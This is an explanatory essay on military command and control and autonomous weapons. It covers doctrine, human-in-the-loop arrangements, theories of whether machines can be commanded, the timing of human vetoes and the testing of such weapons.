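# Controlling Military Forces Through People, Institutions and Machines

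## What command, control and autonomy mean

Command and control (C2) is the exercise of authority and direction over military forces, together with the people, procedures and equipment that make it possible. Command is the lawful authority to direct forces, and it brings responsibility for what they do. Control is how a commander keeps forces acting as directed. Armies have always exercised control through people. Officers give orders and soldiers obey them, and both rely on rank, law and training. Armies now also build some control into machines, through locks, data links, software limits and weapons that act on stored instructions.

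Autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets by themselves once someone has activated them, take this further because they perform steps that used to fall to a soldier under orders. To work out which parts of the relationship between a commander and a force a machine can take over, and which need a human subordinate, we need to know what that relationship consists of between people.

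### The chain of command

A chain of command is the line of superiors and subordinates that runs from the top of an armed force to its most junior member. Each person in it normally answers to one superior. Orders travel down the chain and reports travel up. The chain also sets in advance who takes over when a commander dies. *Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on how commanders should direct their forces, describes how command passed down in Corporal Alvin York's platoon in the Argonne Forest in October 1918. The platoon leader fell early in the attack and a sergeant took command. The sergeant sent a small party behind the German lines, where a machine gun killed six of the party and wounded three. York was the highest-ranking man still unhurt, so he took charge of the remaining seven without needing to be appointed.

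Rank alone does not explain why the seven followed him. The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 6 Command and Control* distinguishes the official authority that the organisation and the law confer through rank and position from the personal authority that other members of the organisation confer on someone for their experience, reputation, character and example. The Marine Corps holds that official authority is rarely enough by itself.

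Official doctrines differ over where command ends and control begins. Under the Army manual, only an individual can command, never a headquarters or an organisation. A commander can delegate authority to a subordinate but not responsibility, so she still answers for how the subordinate uses that authority. *Clarifying Command* (Friedman and Garard, 2020) warns that people often mistake the radios and computers that serve command and control for command and control itself. A working data link can deliver an order but does not make anyone follow it.

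### Mission command and commander's intent

Mission command is a way of commanding in which the superior states the purpose and the limits, and subordinates choose how to act. It allows for the fact that orders become outdated as circumstances change. It comes from the nineteenth-century Prussian army, whose chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, thought that no plan could be relied on past the first encounter with the enemy's main force. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and NATO all say they follow it today, though *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that practice varies a good deal.

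Mission command rests on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end, meant to guide subordinates when their orders don't cover a situation. The Army manual's example is a letter that Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman on 4 April 1864, during the American Civil War. Grant wanted Sherman to break up the opposing army under Joseph Johnston and push as far into enemy country as he could. He left Sherman "free to execute it in your own way" but asked to see a plan. Sherman sent one six days later. Although Grant's instructions to him had not mentioned it, Sherman added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or against a third Union general, Nathaniel Banks. Grant could tell from the reply that Sherman had understood the purpose as well as the task.

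The Army expects subordinates to show "disciplined initiative". They follow the plan until they realise that it no longer suits the situation, then act to achieve the intent and report as soon as they can. Under the manual, this is a duty, not just a permission. The gain must outweigh the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation, and the action must serve the higher commander's purpose.

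Mission command allows tight control where it is needed, so the commander has to judge how tightly to control each phase of an operation. In an air assault, for example, the flight and the landing need exact timing, while the fighting on the ground afterwards needs much less detail.

### One firing line, three forms of control

Suppose an air-defence commander has a missile launcher beside a river. Friendly aircraft will fly north of the river this week, so she wants nobody to fire on any aircraft there. She has three ways to bring that about.

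She can tell the gunner. This is interpersonal control, which works through orders, persuasion, trust and example. The instruction depends on the gunner's memory, understanding and willingness, so it fails if he mishears, forgets, panics or refuses, or if he goes off shift without telling the next man. But he can also notice when the line no longer makes sense, especially if she has told him its purpose. Suppose the friendly aircraft change their route on Thursday and come in south of the river. A gunner who knows that the line was there to protect them will hold his fire and call her, while one who knows only where it runs has less reason to hesitate.

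She can issue a standing order, which is a form of institutional control, meaning control through rank, law, discipline, training and standing procedures. The order binds every gunner who takes over the launcher, including those who have never met her. It works because it is written down, gunners are in the habit of reading orders at the start of a shift, and they know that disobedience has consequences. It fails when nobody reads it, when it conflicts with another order, or when it stays in force after the reason for it has gone. More people than before can notice that the order doesn't fit the situation, including the gunner, a staff officer reviewing old orders, or an alarmed pilot, but most of them lack the authority to change it and must report up the chain of command and wait.

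Or she can have the limit programmed into the launcher. This is technical control, which works through a device or program that causes, limits or prevents an action. The launcher applies the limit using a stored boundary, a calculation of its own position and its sensor's estimate of where the aircraft is. This removes failures caused by fear, fatigue and disobedience but introduces others. A technician may type a wrong coordinate, the sensor may place an aircraft on the wrong side of the river, or a software update may restore last month's boundary. If twenty launchers use the same boundary file, an error in it affects all of them.

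The programmed limit can also do harm even when it works as designed. When the friendly route moves south on Thursday, the launcher can still fire on those aircraft. When enemy bombers appear in the north, the limit blocks a shot that the commander would badly want. The program compares a position with a boundary without taking into account why the boundary was set. A gunner beside the launcher may see the problem but have no way to lift the limit. If the launcher fires by itself, with no gunner, somebody elsewhere has to notice the problem over a link that may not work.

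Designers can build a weapon to consult its operator. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires autonomous weapons to stay within limits of time and area that match the commander's intentions and, if they cannot, to break off or get further input from the operator. This helps when the weapon can detect that it is about to breach a limit. The friendly aircraft south of the river breach no limit, so they would not trigger a request for input from the launcher.

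Real arrangements mix all three forms. If a launcher's override needs a key, a standing procedure determines who holds the key, and whether the holder turns it may depend on how much he trusts the person on the radio.

### Feedback: correcting the error, or changing the goal

Military writers have borrowed an engineering sense of "control", known as feedback control. It has four parts, which a household thermostat illustrates. The desired state is the temperature someone sets, say 20 degrees. The measurement is the thermometer's reading, say 17. The error is the three-degree difference, and the correction is the heating, which runs until the error disappears. Missile guidance works on the same principle, at a speed and precision that the Marine Corps believes only computers can manage.

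The U.S. Marine Corps applies the idea to whole forces. *MCDP 6*, its manual, describes command as the exercise of authority and control as the feedback that shows the commander the gap between the goal and the current situation. The manual's notes trace this to *Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's book on control and communication. On this view, control runs upwards as well as downwards, because reports from subordinates correct the commander.

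The manual opens with an invented campaign in which this goes wrong. A lieutenant named Connors has orders to attack a hill at 1530, starting with five minutes of preparatory fire before her platoon moves in. Through thermal binoculars she sees that the hill is empty, and she twice radios her company to say so. Her marines could walk up unopposed, but the company replies that the fire will start on schedule. It does, the platoon sweeps the empty hill, and Connors reports that her mission is accomplished. Her measurement was good and reached her superiors, but nobody made the correction. Elsewhere in the story, a platoon joins a neighbouring company's fight and comes under that company's commander without its own captain's permission. The captain is briefly furious, then decides this was right. The Marine Corps wrote both episodes to teach its doctrine, so they explain the idea well but are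 not evidence of how often it works in practice.

Connors's report, unlike a thermometer reading, showed that the goal itself was wrong, since she could see no purpose in attacking a deserted hill. A thermostat corrects the temperature but does not change its own setting. If the family goes away for a month, it will heat an empty house until someone turns it down. Engineers can partly solve this by adding a second control loop that adjusts the goal of the first. A motion sensor that detects an empty house can lower the thermostat, and a launcher could take each day's flight routes from a headquarters computer and redraw its own boundary. Machines can therefore revise goals, but only within a range of changes that a designer anticipated, while mission command exists largely to handle changes that nobody anticipated.

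### In, on and out of the loop

People in debates about autonomous weapons are described as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, which is the cycle that runs from observing a situation to acting on it. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of the same manual, divides this cycle into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, with the results feeding the next round of observation.

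A machine with a human in the loop waits for a person to select the target or approve the attack. For example, a launcher may show an aircraft on a screen but not fire until the gunner presses a button. A machine with a human on the loop proceeds while a person watches and can stop it. The Army asks something similar of its human subordinates, who should, when they can, report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after the machine is activated, perhaps because the designers intended this or because the enemy has jammed the link.

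These terms describe an arrangement between operator and machine, and one machine can fit several. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole attack by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack or abort, which puts a person in the loop. Which term applies depends on the rule for using the drone rather than on its airframe, and an army can change that rule quickly.

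The terms also don't specify how much time or information the person has. A gunner is in the loop whether he has three seconds and a blurred dot on a screen or ten minutes and a clear photograph. The terms don't specify which loop they refer to, either. A commander may be out of the loop for firing the missile but firmly in the loop for drawing the line on the map. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz 2025) points out that American policy contains no general requirement for a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often cite one.

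### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. No definition is universally accepted, but this one follows the American wording, which is the most widely cited. The category depends on what a weapon can do unaided, so the American definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes that definition at length.

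Whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where, as Anews explains in an account of the United Nations talks on these weapons. Such a weapon does not need artificial intelligence. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that could already detect and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s, arguably met the definition long before modern AI.

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because its pilot chooses the target and decides to fire. This is true even if the pilot is on another continent and the aircraft holds its own course and height. Steering itself to a target that a person has chosen doesn't make a missile autonomous either, because the missile doesn't select the target.

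Software that only advises falls outside the definition too. Hepworth and colleagues describe a system that merges data from many sensors into one picture for a commander, without recommending or choosing a course of action. It may well influence her decision, but so does all the other information she receives. Other programs propose targets or plans. They are still advisers as long as a person makes the choice, whether or not that person checks the proposals carefully.

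The hardest cases are at the boundary between autonomous weapons and what American policy calls semi-autonomous weapons, which may attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, so the formation that someone selected no longer exists. If the drones then hunt for single tanks across the area, it is unclear whether the original selection still covers those tanks or the drones are selecting their own targets.

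## How official doctrine defines command and control

Military doctrine is the set of principles an armed force publishes to guide its members. It is authoritative but leaves them room for judgement. Its definitions of command and control matter for autonomous weapons because they show which jobs the force reserves for people.

Doctrine is much better evidence of what an institution professes than of what its units do, as mission command shows. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Anything Simple and Clear Cut Mission Command Response* recounts the historian David Stahel's argument that mission command never had a golden age and that the Prussian and German armies applied it unevenly, if at all. In a 2019 article cited by War Room, the U.S. Army War College's online journal, General Stephen Townsend and two co-authors made a similar complaint about the U.S. Army, writing that bureaucracy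 in garrison often conflicted with mission command.

### The American joint definition

All American forces share a short definition of command and control (C2), found in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021). It defines C2 as a designated commander's use of authority and direction over the forces given to her for a mission, and doesn't mention equipment.

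An older definition of command and control (C2) included equipment such as radios and computers, alongside people. *Rethinking Command & Control* (Curts and Campbell, 2006) quotes the dictionary's 1994 edition, which added that commanders perform C2 through "an arrangement of personnel, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures". The 2021 edition has nearly the same list under a separate entry, "command and control system", meaning what a commander needs to plan, direct and control operations. The editors may have dropped the sentence from the C2 definition because of their rule that a definition should cover what a term is and leave out how or why people use it.

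Someone could argue from the older wording that an autonomous launcher was part of the arrangement through which a commander exercises C2. Under the newer wording, it is at most part of the system that supports her, or simply part of the force she directs, and neither version gives it any authority.

Equipment can still stop a commander from using her authority. Lieutenant General John Fairfield, then in charge of communications at U.S. Air Force headquarters, described such a failure in an account that Curts and Campbell reproduce. During a 1996 exercise, the system for issuing flying orders stopped working because a commercial software licence had expired, not because anyone in the chain of command had decided to withhold the orders. The programmer who wrote the lockout had left the software company, which had no access to his code, so the Air Force tracked him down through the phone book.

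The dictionary also defines "command" as an order that expresses the commander's will for a particular action. Machines such as drones and printers can receive commands in this sense. Command in the first sense is the lawful authority a person holds by virtue of rank or assignment, and sending a signal to a machine doesn't place it under that authority.

### The art of command and the science of control

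The U.S. Army used to pair the "art of command" with the "science of control", as in the preface to its *ADP 6-0* (2012). The 2019 edition no longer defines either phrase, but the Army still considers command more art than science, because it involves intangibles that call for judgement, and control more science than art, because it relies on objectivity and analysis.

"Science" here means measurement, and the Army's examples include how fast units move, how quickly they use up supplies and what their weapons can do. A staff officer who works out that a convoy can't reach a bridge before dark is practising the science of control, whether she uses a computer or a pencil. The Army also lists ethical and legal considerations among the factors that bind units, though these are much harder to measure. It acknowledges that control takes some art too, because commanders have to judge how able their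 subordinates are and how much is likely to go wrong.

The Army defines control as regulating forces and their functions to accomplish the mission in line with the commander's intent. That definition could cover a boundary programmed into a launcher. But the Army lists the commander's intent, orders, control measures (such as boundaries on a map) and standing procedures as the aids to control, and all of these normally depend on people to follow them.

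The Army has also changed its terminology, replacing "command and control" with "mission command" in its 2012 doctrine and using the new term for a philosophy, a system and a function. By 2019 it had concluded that this gave its leaders conflicting expectations, and it brought the older term back. In the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, Colonel Rich Creed, who directed the office responsible for Army doctrine, defended the older term as "still fundamental to the art and science of warfare". Because the terms have changed between editions, it would be unwise to base an argument about autonomous weapons on the wording of one edition.

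### People before equipment

The U.S. Marine Corps published its manual on command and control in October 1996 and still lists it as current. The manual can stay in force partly because its doctrine doesn't depend on any particular technology, as the Department of the Navy explains in the foreword, which describes equipment as a means to an end. The Corps names people as the first element of command and control, ahead of information and the supporting structure of equipment and facilities.

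A fictional episode in the U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control* shows why. A general sees a stream of enemy helicopters on a screen and suspects a major airborne operation. His intelligence chief tells him that staff have checked and that the sensors misidentified power lines blowing in the wind. The chief adds that the equipment is great as long as nobody is fooled into thinking it is smart.

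The Marine Corps regards air traffic control, coordinating supporting fire and aiming weapons as mainly procedural or technical forms of C2, and it doesn't claim that people must do everything. But its manual sets these aside to concentrate on the overall conduct of operations, so it offers the least guidance on the tasks that autonomous weapons perform.

The Marine Corps argues against tight control of military forces. A chess player moves each piece exactly, but a commander's pieces are people, who react to what they see, try to survive and make mistakes. The Corps would settle for something closer to the willing cooperation of a basketball team. Autonomous weapons weaken part of this argument, since a drone doesn't get frightened or tired, but commanders still can't control the enemy or the weather. The Corps also argues that a system becomes unpredictable when each part responds to its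 own circumstances and thereby changes those of the others, even if the parts are simple. Fifty drones hunting over the same town would be such a system, even if each one followed its program perfectly.

In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) warn that a commander who can communicate with almost every unit may be tempted to direct the units' movements personally instead of coaching subordinates.

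### Control as a limited authority

NATO and Australia define "control" as a kind of authority, a meaning that has little to do with machines. In NATO's 1988 definitions, which Curts and Campbell quote, command is the authority vested in an individual to direct, coordinate and control military forces. Control is a narrower authority that covers only part of the activities of subordinate organisations, or of organisations that aren't normally under that commander. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) defines control in almost the same words.

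Suppose an Australian frigate joins an American task group for a month. The American admiral might receive authority over where the frigate sails and which part of the sky it watches, while its Australian superiors keep authority over discipline, promotions and whether it stays. American joint doctrine has the same kind of arrangement, and the U.S. Department of Defense lists "operational control" and "tactical control" among the relationships between commanders. If the frigate carries autonomous drones, the admiral exercises control over its captain, who is responsible for carrying out orders, while the drones only execute their settings.

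Australia also describes control as a set of activities, which does not fit easily with its definition of control as an authority. Like the U.S. Army, it calls control more of a science than an art and breaks it down into direction, feedback, information and communication. Machines already perform some of these activities. A separate paper, the Australian Defence Force's *ADF Concept for Command and Control of the Future Force*, drops authority from the definition altogether. It redefines control as coordinating forces towards outcomes that command has determined, and assigns it to "elements" that integrate what the forces do, a term that could cover a staff section or a computer program.

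The 2024 doctrine is firmer on command. It says a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and that she makes decisions and leads. The U.S. Army lists four of these five elements, omitting accountability, although it does hold its commanders accountable. Australia expanded its treatment of the subject after an official inquiry into its forces' conduct in Afghanistan identified a shortcoming in the doctrine. Australian commanders are now accountable for whatever happens under their command, regardless of what they knew or whether they were at fault. The doctrine's model is an American general who publicly accepted responsibility for a 2017 raid in Yemen that killed a serviceman and caused, by his own estimate, between four and 12 civilian casualties. An autonomous weapon makes decisions in a narrow sense, but it can't accept responsibility for them as he did.

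The Australian Defence Force accepts that artificial intelligence may replace some human functions in its networks, but it opposes replacing people who can judge intuitively and creatively with systems that can't. This objection would weaken if machines acquired such judgement. Its second argument, that people need to be able to work without networks because enemies can attack and disrupt them, would still apply. Australia also wants procedures for detecting machine errors and avoiding automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it.

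### Russian and Chinese terms

Russian military writers often use one word, *upravlenie*, where English has "command" and "control". It covers directing troops (*upravlenie voiskami*), fire control (*upravlenie ognem*), running an organisation and steering a machine. The Russian translation of Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* also used *upravlenie* for the "control" in its subtitle, so a Soviet officer could read about controlling machines and directing troops under the same term.

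Russian forces also have the principle of *yedinonachalie*, or one-man command, under which a single commander holds full authority over a unit and answers for it personally. English translations of *upravlenie* can mislead readers, because "control" may make a passage about leading people sound like engineering, and "command" may make a passage about software sound like leadership.

Chinese has separate words for command (*zhihui*) and control (*kongzhi*). Yet the People's Liberation Army called its long programme to computerise its headquarters *zhihui zidonghua*, or "command automation". The programme was mostly about gathering, passing on and processing information and helping commanders to plan, roughly what American forces would call a C2 system. Despite its name, it did not transfer authority to computers. Chinese writers have since largely switched to "command information system".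 The American rule that only an individual can command also does not fully fit Chinese units, where commanders and political commissars share leadership under a Party committee.

### Is command human and control technical?

Western doctrine gives good support to the idea that command is the human part of C2, but less to the idea that control is the technical part. NATO, the United States and Australia all vest command in a person. The Mitchell Forum's *C2 Terms of Reference* (2023) points out that American joint doctrine describes command as an art of motivating and directing people. Australia holds that command depends on actions only humans can perform. The Canadian researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann likewise define command as an expression of human will.

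These doctrines mostly treat control as institutional, with devices among its tools. In NATO's definition and Australia's formal one, control is an authority that one commander holds over other people's organisations. In an Australian headquarters, the staff exercise it on the commander's behalf. The U.S. Army's "science" of control concerns what people can measure. The U.S. Marine Corps comes closest to supporting the common reading of control as the work of machines, because its idea of control as feedback comes from engineering and some of its examples run on computers. But much of the feedback in its illustrative story comes from marines talking on the radio.

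In NATO's sense of the word, control is an authority, and somebody is supposed to answer for its use. An army that automated all control would take that authority away from that person. Someone who follows the common reading, that control is technical, may mistakenly suppose that such automation would leave command intact.

### Acting without a fresh order

Armed forces already have rules that let subordinates act without a new order each time. An autonomous weapon could partly follow these rules, but they were written for people.

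Airspace doctrine has two methods of keeping aircraft apart and sending them where they are needed. Under positive control (which has a different meaning in nuclear doctrine), controllers track each aircraft electronically and direct it. Under procedural control, pilots keep to routes, heights and times agreed beforehand, so nobody has to watch them continuously. Britain's Fighter Command used an early version of positive control in the Battle of Britain in 1940, when its controllers guided fighters to meet German aircraft that radar stations and observers had reported. The Germans had more capable radars, according to the Australian Defence Force, but the British were better organised to pass on what theirs detected.

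An autonomous drone could comply with both methods. It can broadcast its identity and position, turn when a controller sends a new heading, and stay below 150 metres until two o'clock. But both methods assume that a pilot will notice when she shouldn't follow an instruction. If a controller directs her towards a mountain, she replies that she can't comply. If she finds another aircraft in her corridor, she leaves the corridor and reports it afterwards. Designers can add terrain warnings and collision avoidance because they can foresee those dangers. But Australia also wants its people to treat procedures as tools that they can modify or discard as the situation requires.

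Air-defence commanders use weapons control statuses to tell many crews at once how freely they may fire. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at any aircraft that it has not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at aircraft that it has positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

A program could apply these rules faster and more consistently than a crew. It would need a sensor that sorts aircraft into friendly, hostile and unknown, and a setting that headquarters can change. The program would also act on the sensor's mistakes. If the sensor misclassified power lines as helicopters, a launcher on "weapons free" could fire at the power lines.

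Automating a launcher would raise two difficulties even with a perfect sensor. First, "weapons free" permits a gunner to fire but doesn't require it. He may hold his fire because the unknown aircraft is flying slowly along an airline route with its lights on. A launcher built to attack everything the status allows would turn the permission into an instruction. Second, the meaning of "self-defence" under "weapons hold" is clear enough when the crew is five people in a truck. If the launcher has no crew, somebody must decide in advance whether "self-defence" covers the launcher itself, any soldiers nearby, or nothing at all.

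American joint terminology also separates "committing" a missile unit, which means having it prepare to engage, from authorising it to fire. Designers of an autonomous launcher could keep the pause between these two steps or remove it to save time.

Command by negation, a naval practice, gives subordinates the most freedom because they act on their own plans unless the commander forbids it. In an American task group, for example, the officer responsible for air defence can order an engagement while his superior follows the reports and speaks up only to object. The practice suits navies, which have a long habit of independence. As Curts and Campbell point out, early captains could communicate with almost nobody after leaving port, so they sailed with their orders and dealt with surprises themselves. Under similar Australian doctrine for land, sea and air, subordinate commanders can settle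 matters among themselves, and their superior can approve by staying silent.

An autonomous weapon could announce a target, wait twenty seconds, and attack unless someone vetoed it, which would put a human on the loop. But command by negation assumes a subordinate who can tell which of his plans the commander would want to hear about, and who raises those early. A weapon that announces every target in the same way leaves the commander to work out which ones need her attention. Australia's rule of thumb is that one person can effectively command three to seven subordinate organisations, and that beyond some point she starts to treat them as a single inflexible mass. The rule concerns human units, but a commander receiving target announcements from forty drones could easily have the same problem.

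Silence is also ambiguous, because a subordinate who receives no veto cannot tell whether the commander approved or the veto got lost. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and Egypt, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered a reconnaissance ship, the USS *Liberty*, to move further from the coast. Headquarters sent five high-priority messages, but none arrived for more than 13 hours. By then Israeli aircraft and patrol boats had attacked the ship, apparently by mistake, and killed 34 Americans. The missing message was an ordinary order, but a veto can get lost in the same way.

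Doctrine sets different rules for people and machines in cases of doubt. Under Australian doctrine, subordinates who are unsure whether to contact their commander or seize a fleeting opportunity should seize it if they can do so within the commander's intent. The doctrine treats neglecting an opportunity as worse than an honest misjudgement. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons instead requires a weapon that can't keep to its limits to stop or request human input. Australia can tell people to act because it expects them to have understood what the commander wanted.

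## Theories of whether machines can be commanded

A commander can switch on an autonomous launcher, set its limits and signal it to stop. Whether this counts as commanding it, as she would a gunner, depends on what a subordinate must contribute. Doctrine rarely defines that contribution because it was written with human subordinates in mind. Theorists who have tried to define it disagree about what a machine lacks. Some say creativity, some say responsibility, and others think that careful design can make up for most of the difference.

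### Van Creveld's command system

In *Command in War* (1985), the Israeli military historian Martin van Creveld compared how commanders directed their forces from antiquity to the 1970s. He divided a command system into organisations, such as a general's staff; procedures, such as the way reports circulate inside a headquarters; and technical means, from the battle standard to the radio. All three help a commander cope with uncertainty about the enemy and her own troops.

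An autonomous launcher looks like a technical means because it is equipment, but it also takes over work from procedures and the organisation. The launcher beside the river compares each aircraft with a boundary, which a gunner would do by following a procedure, and it replaces the gunner, who belonged to the organisation. Van Creveld's categories help identify such transfers. They don't show whether anything is lost in them, because they describe what a commander has to work with, not what a subordinate owes her.

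Pigeau and McCann's *Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002) quotes van Creveld's description of an American company commander in Vietnam, fighting on the ground while his battalion commander watched from a helicopter. The brigade commander circled about a thousand feet above that, and the division commander circled higher still. Radios and helicopters made this supervision possible, but van Creveld thought that armies generally coped better when they divided up a task so that each part could manage with less information from above.

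The subordinates in his cases could manage without messages because they understood the larger plan and could change their own part in it. His cases are therefore weak evidence for how an autonomous weapon without that understanding would perform under that approach, even though it needs few messages.

### Pigeau and McCann: only humans command

Pigeau and McCann started from the person rather than the system. They found NATO's definitions of command and control circular, so they wrote their own. They defined command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission" and control as the structures and processes that command devises to enable itself and to manage risk.

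This definition of control covers military law, rules of engagement and even the chain of command as well as machinery, and feedback in the engineering sense is only a small part of it. Their earlier chapter *Redefining Command and Control* (2000) repeated a 1996 formula that equated control with technology. Under the later definition, the standing order about the river and the boundary in the launcher's software both count as control, and somebody has to invent them and change them when they stop working.

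Pigeau and McCann illustrate why will matters with the example of a work-to-rule, in which employees do only what their written duties require. It disrupts a business because no set of rules covers all the small problems that staff normally solve out of goodwill. The workers are as creative as before but no longer want to use their creativity for the employer. A launcher is comparable to a permanent work-to-rule in that it has no goodwill to add or withdraw.

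Pigeau and McCann also distinguish commanding from giving orders. A soldier who decides for herself when to open fire is commanding, even if she is alone, and she is controlling when she then watches her shots and corrects her aim. If someone else tells her exactly when to start and stop firing, that person commands and she only controls. An officer who passes on an order unchanged isn't commanding either, because she has added nothing to it.

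On this account, the commander by the river commands when she works out the conditions under which the launcher should fire, and the launcher controls when it tracks an aircraft and aims. The launcher can therefore be commanded, but it can't reinterpret an order that no longer fits the situation, as Pigeau and McCann expect even the most junior soldier to do.

Their conclusion that no machine can command, however capable it becomes, follows partly from how they define command, as an expression of *human* will. The argument therefore depends on their reasons for restricting command to humans. They argue that only humans think flexibly enough, accept responsibility for success or failure, and have the drive to do more than a satisfactory job.

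Flexible thinking is the weakest of these reasons. Norbert Wiener had argued four decades earlier that machines could show originality, and game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, have since made moves that puzzled both experts and their own programmers. Responsibility is a better reason because it doesn't depend on how clever the machine is.

Pigeau and McCann describe a person's capacity for command along three dimensions. Competency covers physical, intellectual, emotional and interpersonal skills. Authority can be official or personal, a distinction that the Marine Corps also draws. Responsibility includes a willingness to answer to superiors and followers, as well as an obligation to the mission that the person feels without having it imposed. A superior can list what a subordinate must answer for, but the subordinate doesn't have responsibility until they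 accept it.

Skill, authority and responsibility should grow together over a career. A recruit with few skills should have little authority or responsibility, and a general should have a lot of each. Pigeau and McCann call authority without responsibility "dangerous command" and responsibility without enough authority "ineffectual command". Their example of ineffectual command is Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who led the United Nations force in Rwanda. He felt deeply responsible for the mission but lacked the power to carry it out.

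Suppose the commander by the river lets the launcher choose its own targets. It hits aircraft more reliably than the gunner did, so it has at least one kind of competency, and she has delegated the decision to fire. Because the launcher can't accept responsibility for that decision, Pigeau and McCann would class it as dangerous command. The commander is still responsible for what the launcher hits but has less control over it, so she moves towards ineffectual command. Making the launcher more accurate could worsen the imbalance, because the army would have more reason to delegate to it even though it still couldn't accept responsibility.

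A defender of the launcher could reply that nobody gave it any authority. Under American doctrine only a person can hold command, so the commander keeps all of hers and uses the launcher as she would a mine or a missile. This reply is convincing if she decides where the launcher operates, for how long and against what, and can expect it to behave as she intends. It is less convincing if she turns it on for a month and learns what it hit only from news reports, because she then has little practical influence over the result, even though her legal authority is the same.

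Pigeau and McCann urge armed forces to think carefully before giving automated systems this kind of power, but they don't call for a ban. Their three dimensions are a proposal. The researchers had only begun collecting data to test their ideas, and the article reports none.

### Wiener: machines too fast to interrupt

The Marine Corps's use of feedback assumes that someone can correct an error in time. Wiener, who developed the idea of feedback, warned that this might not hold. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), a lecture he gave in December 1959 and published in *Science* the following May, attacks the belief that a machine must stay subject to people because people made it. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training. Wiener worried that people might understand such machines too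 late, as a driver may see a wall and brake but still hit it. He did not conclude that the machines were beyond human understanding.

His warning leads to a simple test of whether an operator has a veto. Let *u* be the time she needs to understand the situation and decide, *t* the total time that messages take to reach her and return, and *a* the time between the weapon's announcement of a target and its shot. She has a veto only if:

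*u* + *t* < *a*

If a weapon fires after 8 seconds, and the person overseeing it needs 6 seconds to understand the situation and the messages take another 3, her veto arrives after 9 seconds, one second too late. She cannot stop the weapon from firing, even if she is alert, the stop button works, and the written procedure gives her the right to object.

Designers can change any of the three numbers, but doing so has drawbacks. If a faster link cuts transmission to 1 second, the veto arrives after 7 seconds, with 1 second to spare. If a simpler display cuts understanding to 4 seconds, the total is also 7, but she may have saved the time by reading a "hostile" label instead of judging the evidence. If the weapon waits 12 seconds, she has 3 seconds to spare, but an incoming missile that lands in 10 seconds would hit before the weapon fires.

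If 4 seconds is her average time to understand, she will often take longer, and with one second to spare, many of her vetoes will be late. When there are several targets at once, more vetoes will be late because the later targets have to wait for her attention.

The test applies to a person on the loop. If she is in the loop, the weapon doesn't fire without her, but with the same 9 seconds it may fire too late to stop an attack. The designers' choice between the two arrangements therefore determines whether a slow operator fails to stop a mistaken shot or approves a needed one too late.

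Wiener thought an operator needs information as well as time to control a machine. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position. A person may likewise have the power to stop a machine but lack the information to know when she should. If she sees only a dot on a screen, she can't make good use of another twenty seconds.

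The warning also applies when people have time to intervene. Wiener imagined a bottle factory run by a program that maximizes output. Its owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He had half a year to intervene, but nothing alerted him to the problem.

### What takes the place of punishment

Economists use principal-agent theory to explain how one person gets another to do a job. The principal delegates the job to an agent, whose aims may differ from hers and whose conduct she can't fully observe. The political scientist Peter Feaver applied it to civilian control of the armed forces in *Armed Servants* (2003), treating political leaders as principals who decide how closely to monitor their generals and when to punish them.

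The theory in its simplest form compares what an agent gains by disobeying with what he can expect to lose. If the gain is *g*, the chance of getting caught is *p* and the cost of the punishment to him is *c*, he obeys when:

*g* < *p* × *c*

The gunner might be tempted to skip reading the standing orders at the start of his shift because the time saved is worth, say, 10 points to him. If his sergeant catches one lapse in five, the punishment must take away more than 50 points to deter him. If she checks half of his shifts, more than 20 is enough. Incentives also help, because a gunner who hopes for promotion has more to lose if he is caught.

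These tools have limits even with people. Punishment can make the gunner read the orders, but it can't easily make him notice that the friendly aircraft have changed their route. An army that relies on punishment alone gets the work-to-rule that Pigeau and McCann describe, so armies also put great effort into training, loyalty and trust.

The threat of monitoring and punishment doesn't deter a launcher, which loses nothing when someone punishes it. The launcher also has no private interest in avoiding work, which solves part of the principal's problem. But she loses a way to correct it. Monitoring can reveal its mistakes, but the prospect of monitoring won't make them less likely.

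Testers must do much of this work before the launcher goes into service. A statistical rule of thumb is that if a machine completes *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a wrong shot, they can be fairly sure that fewer than 1 shot in 100 will be wrong. To be equally sure that fewer than 1 in 1,000 will be wrong, they need about 3,000 trials without a wrong shot.

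The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the fighting, but an enemy has good reason to make the fighting different. Testers may also have to start again after a software update.

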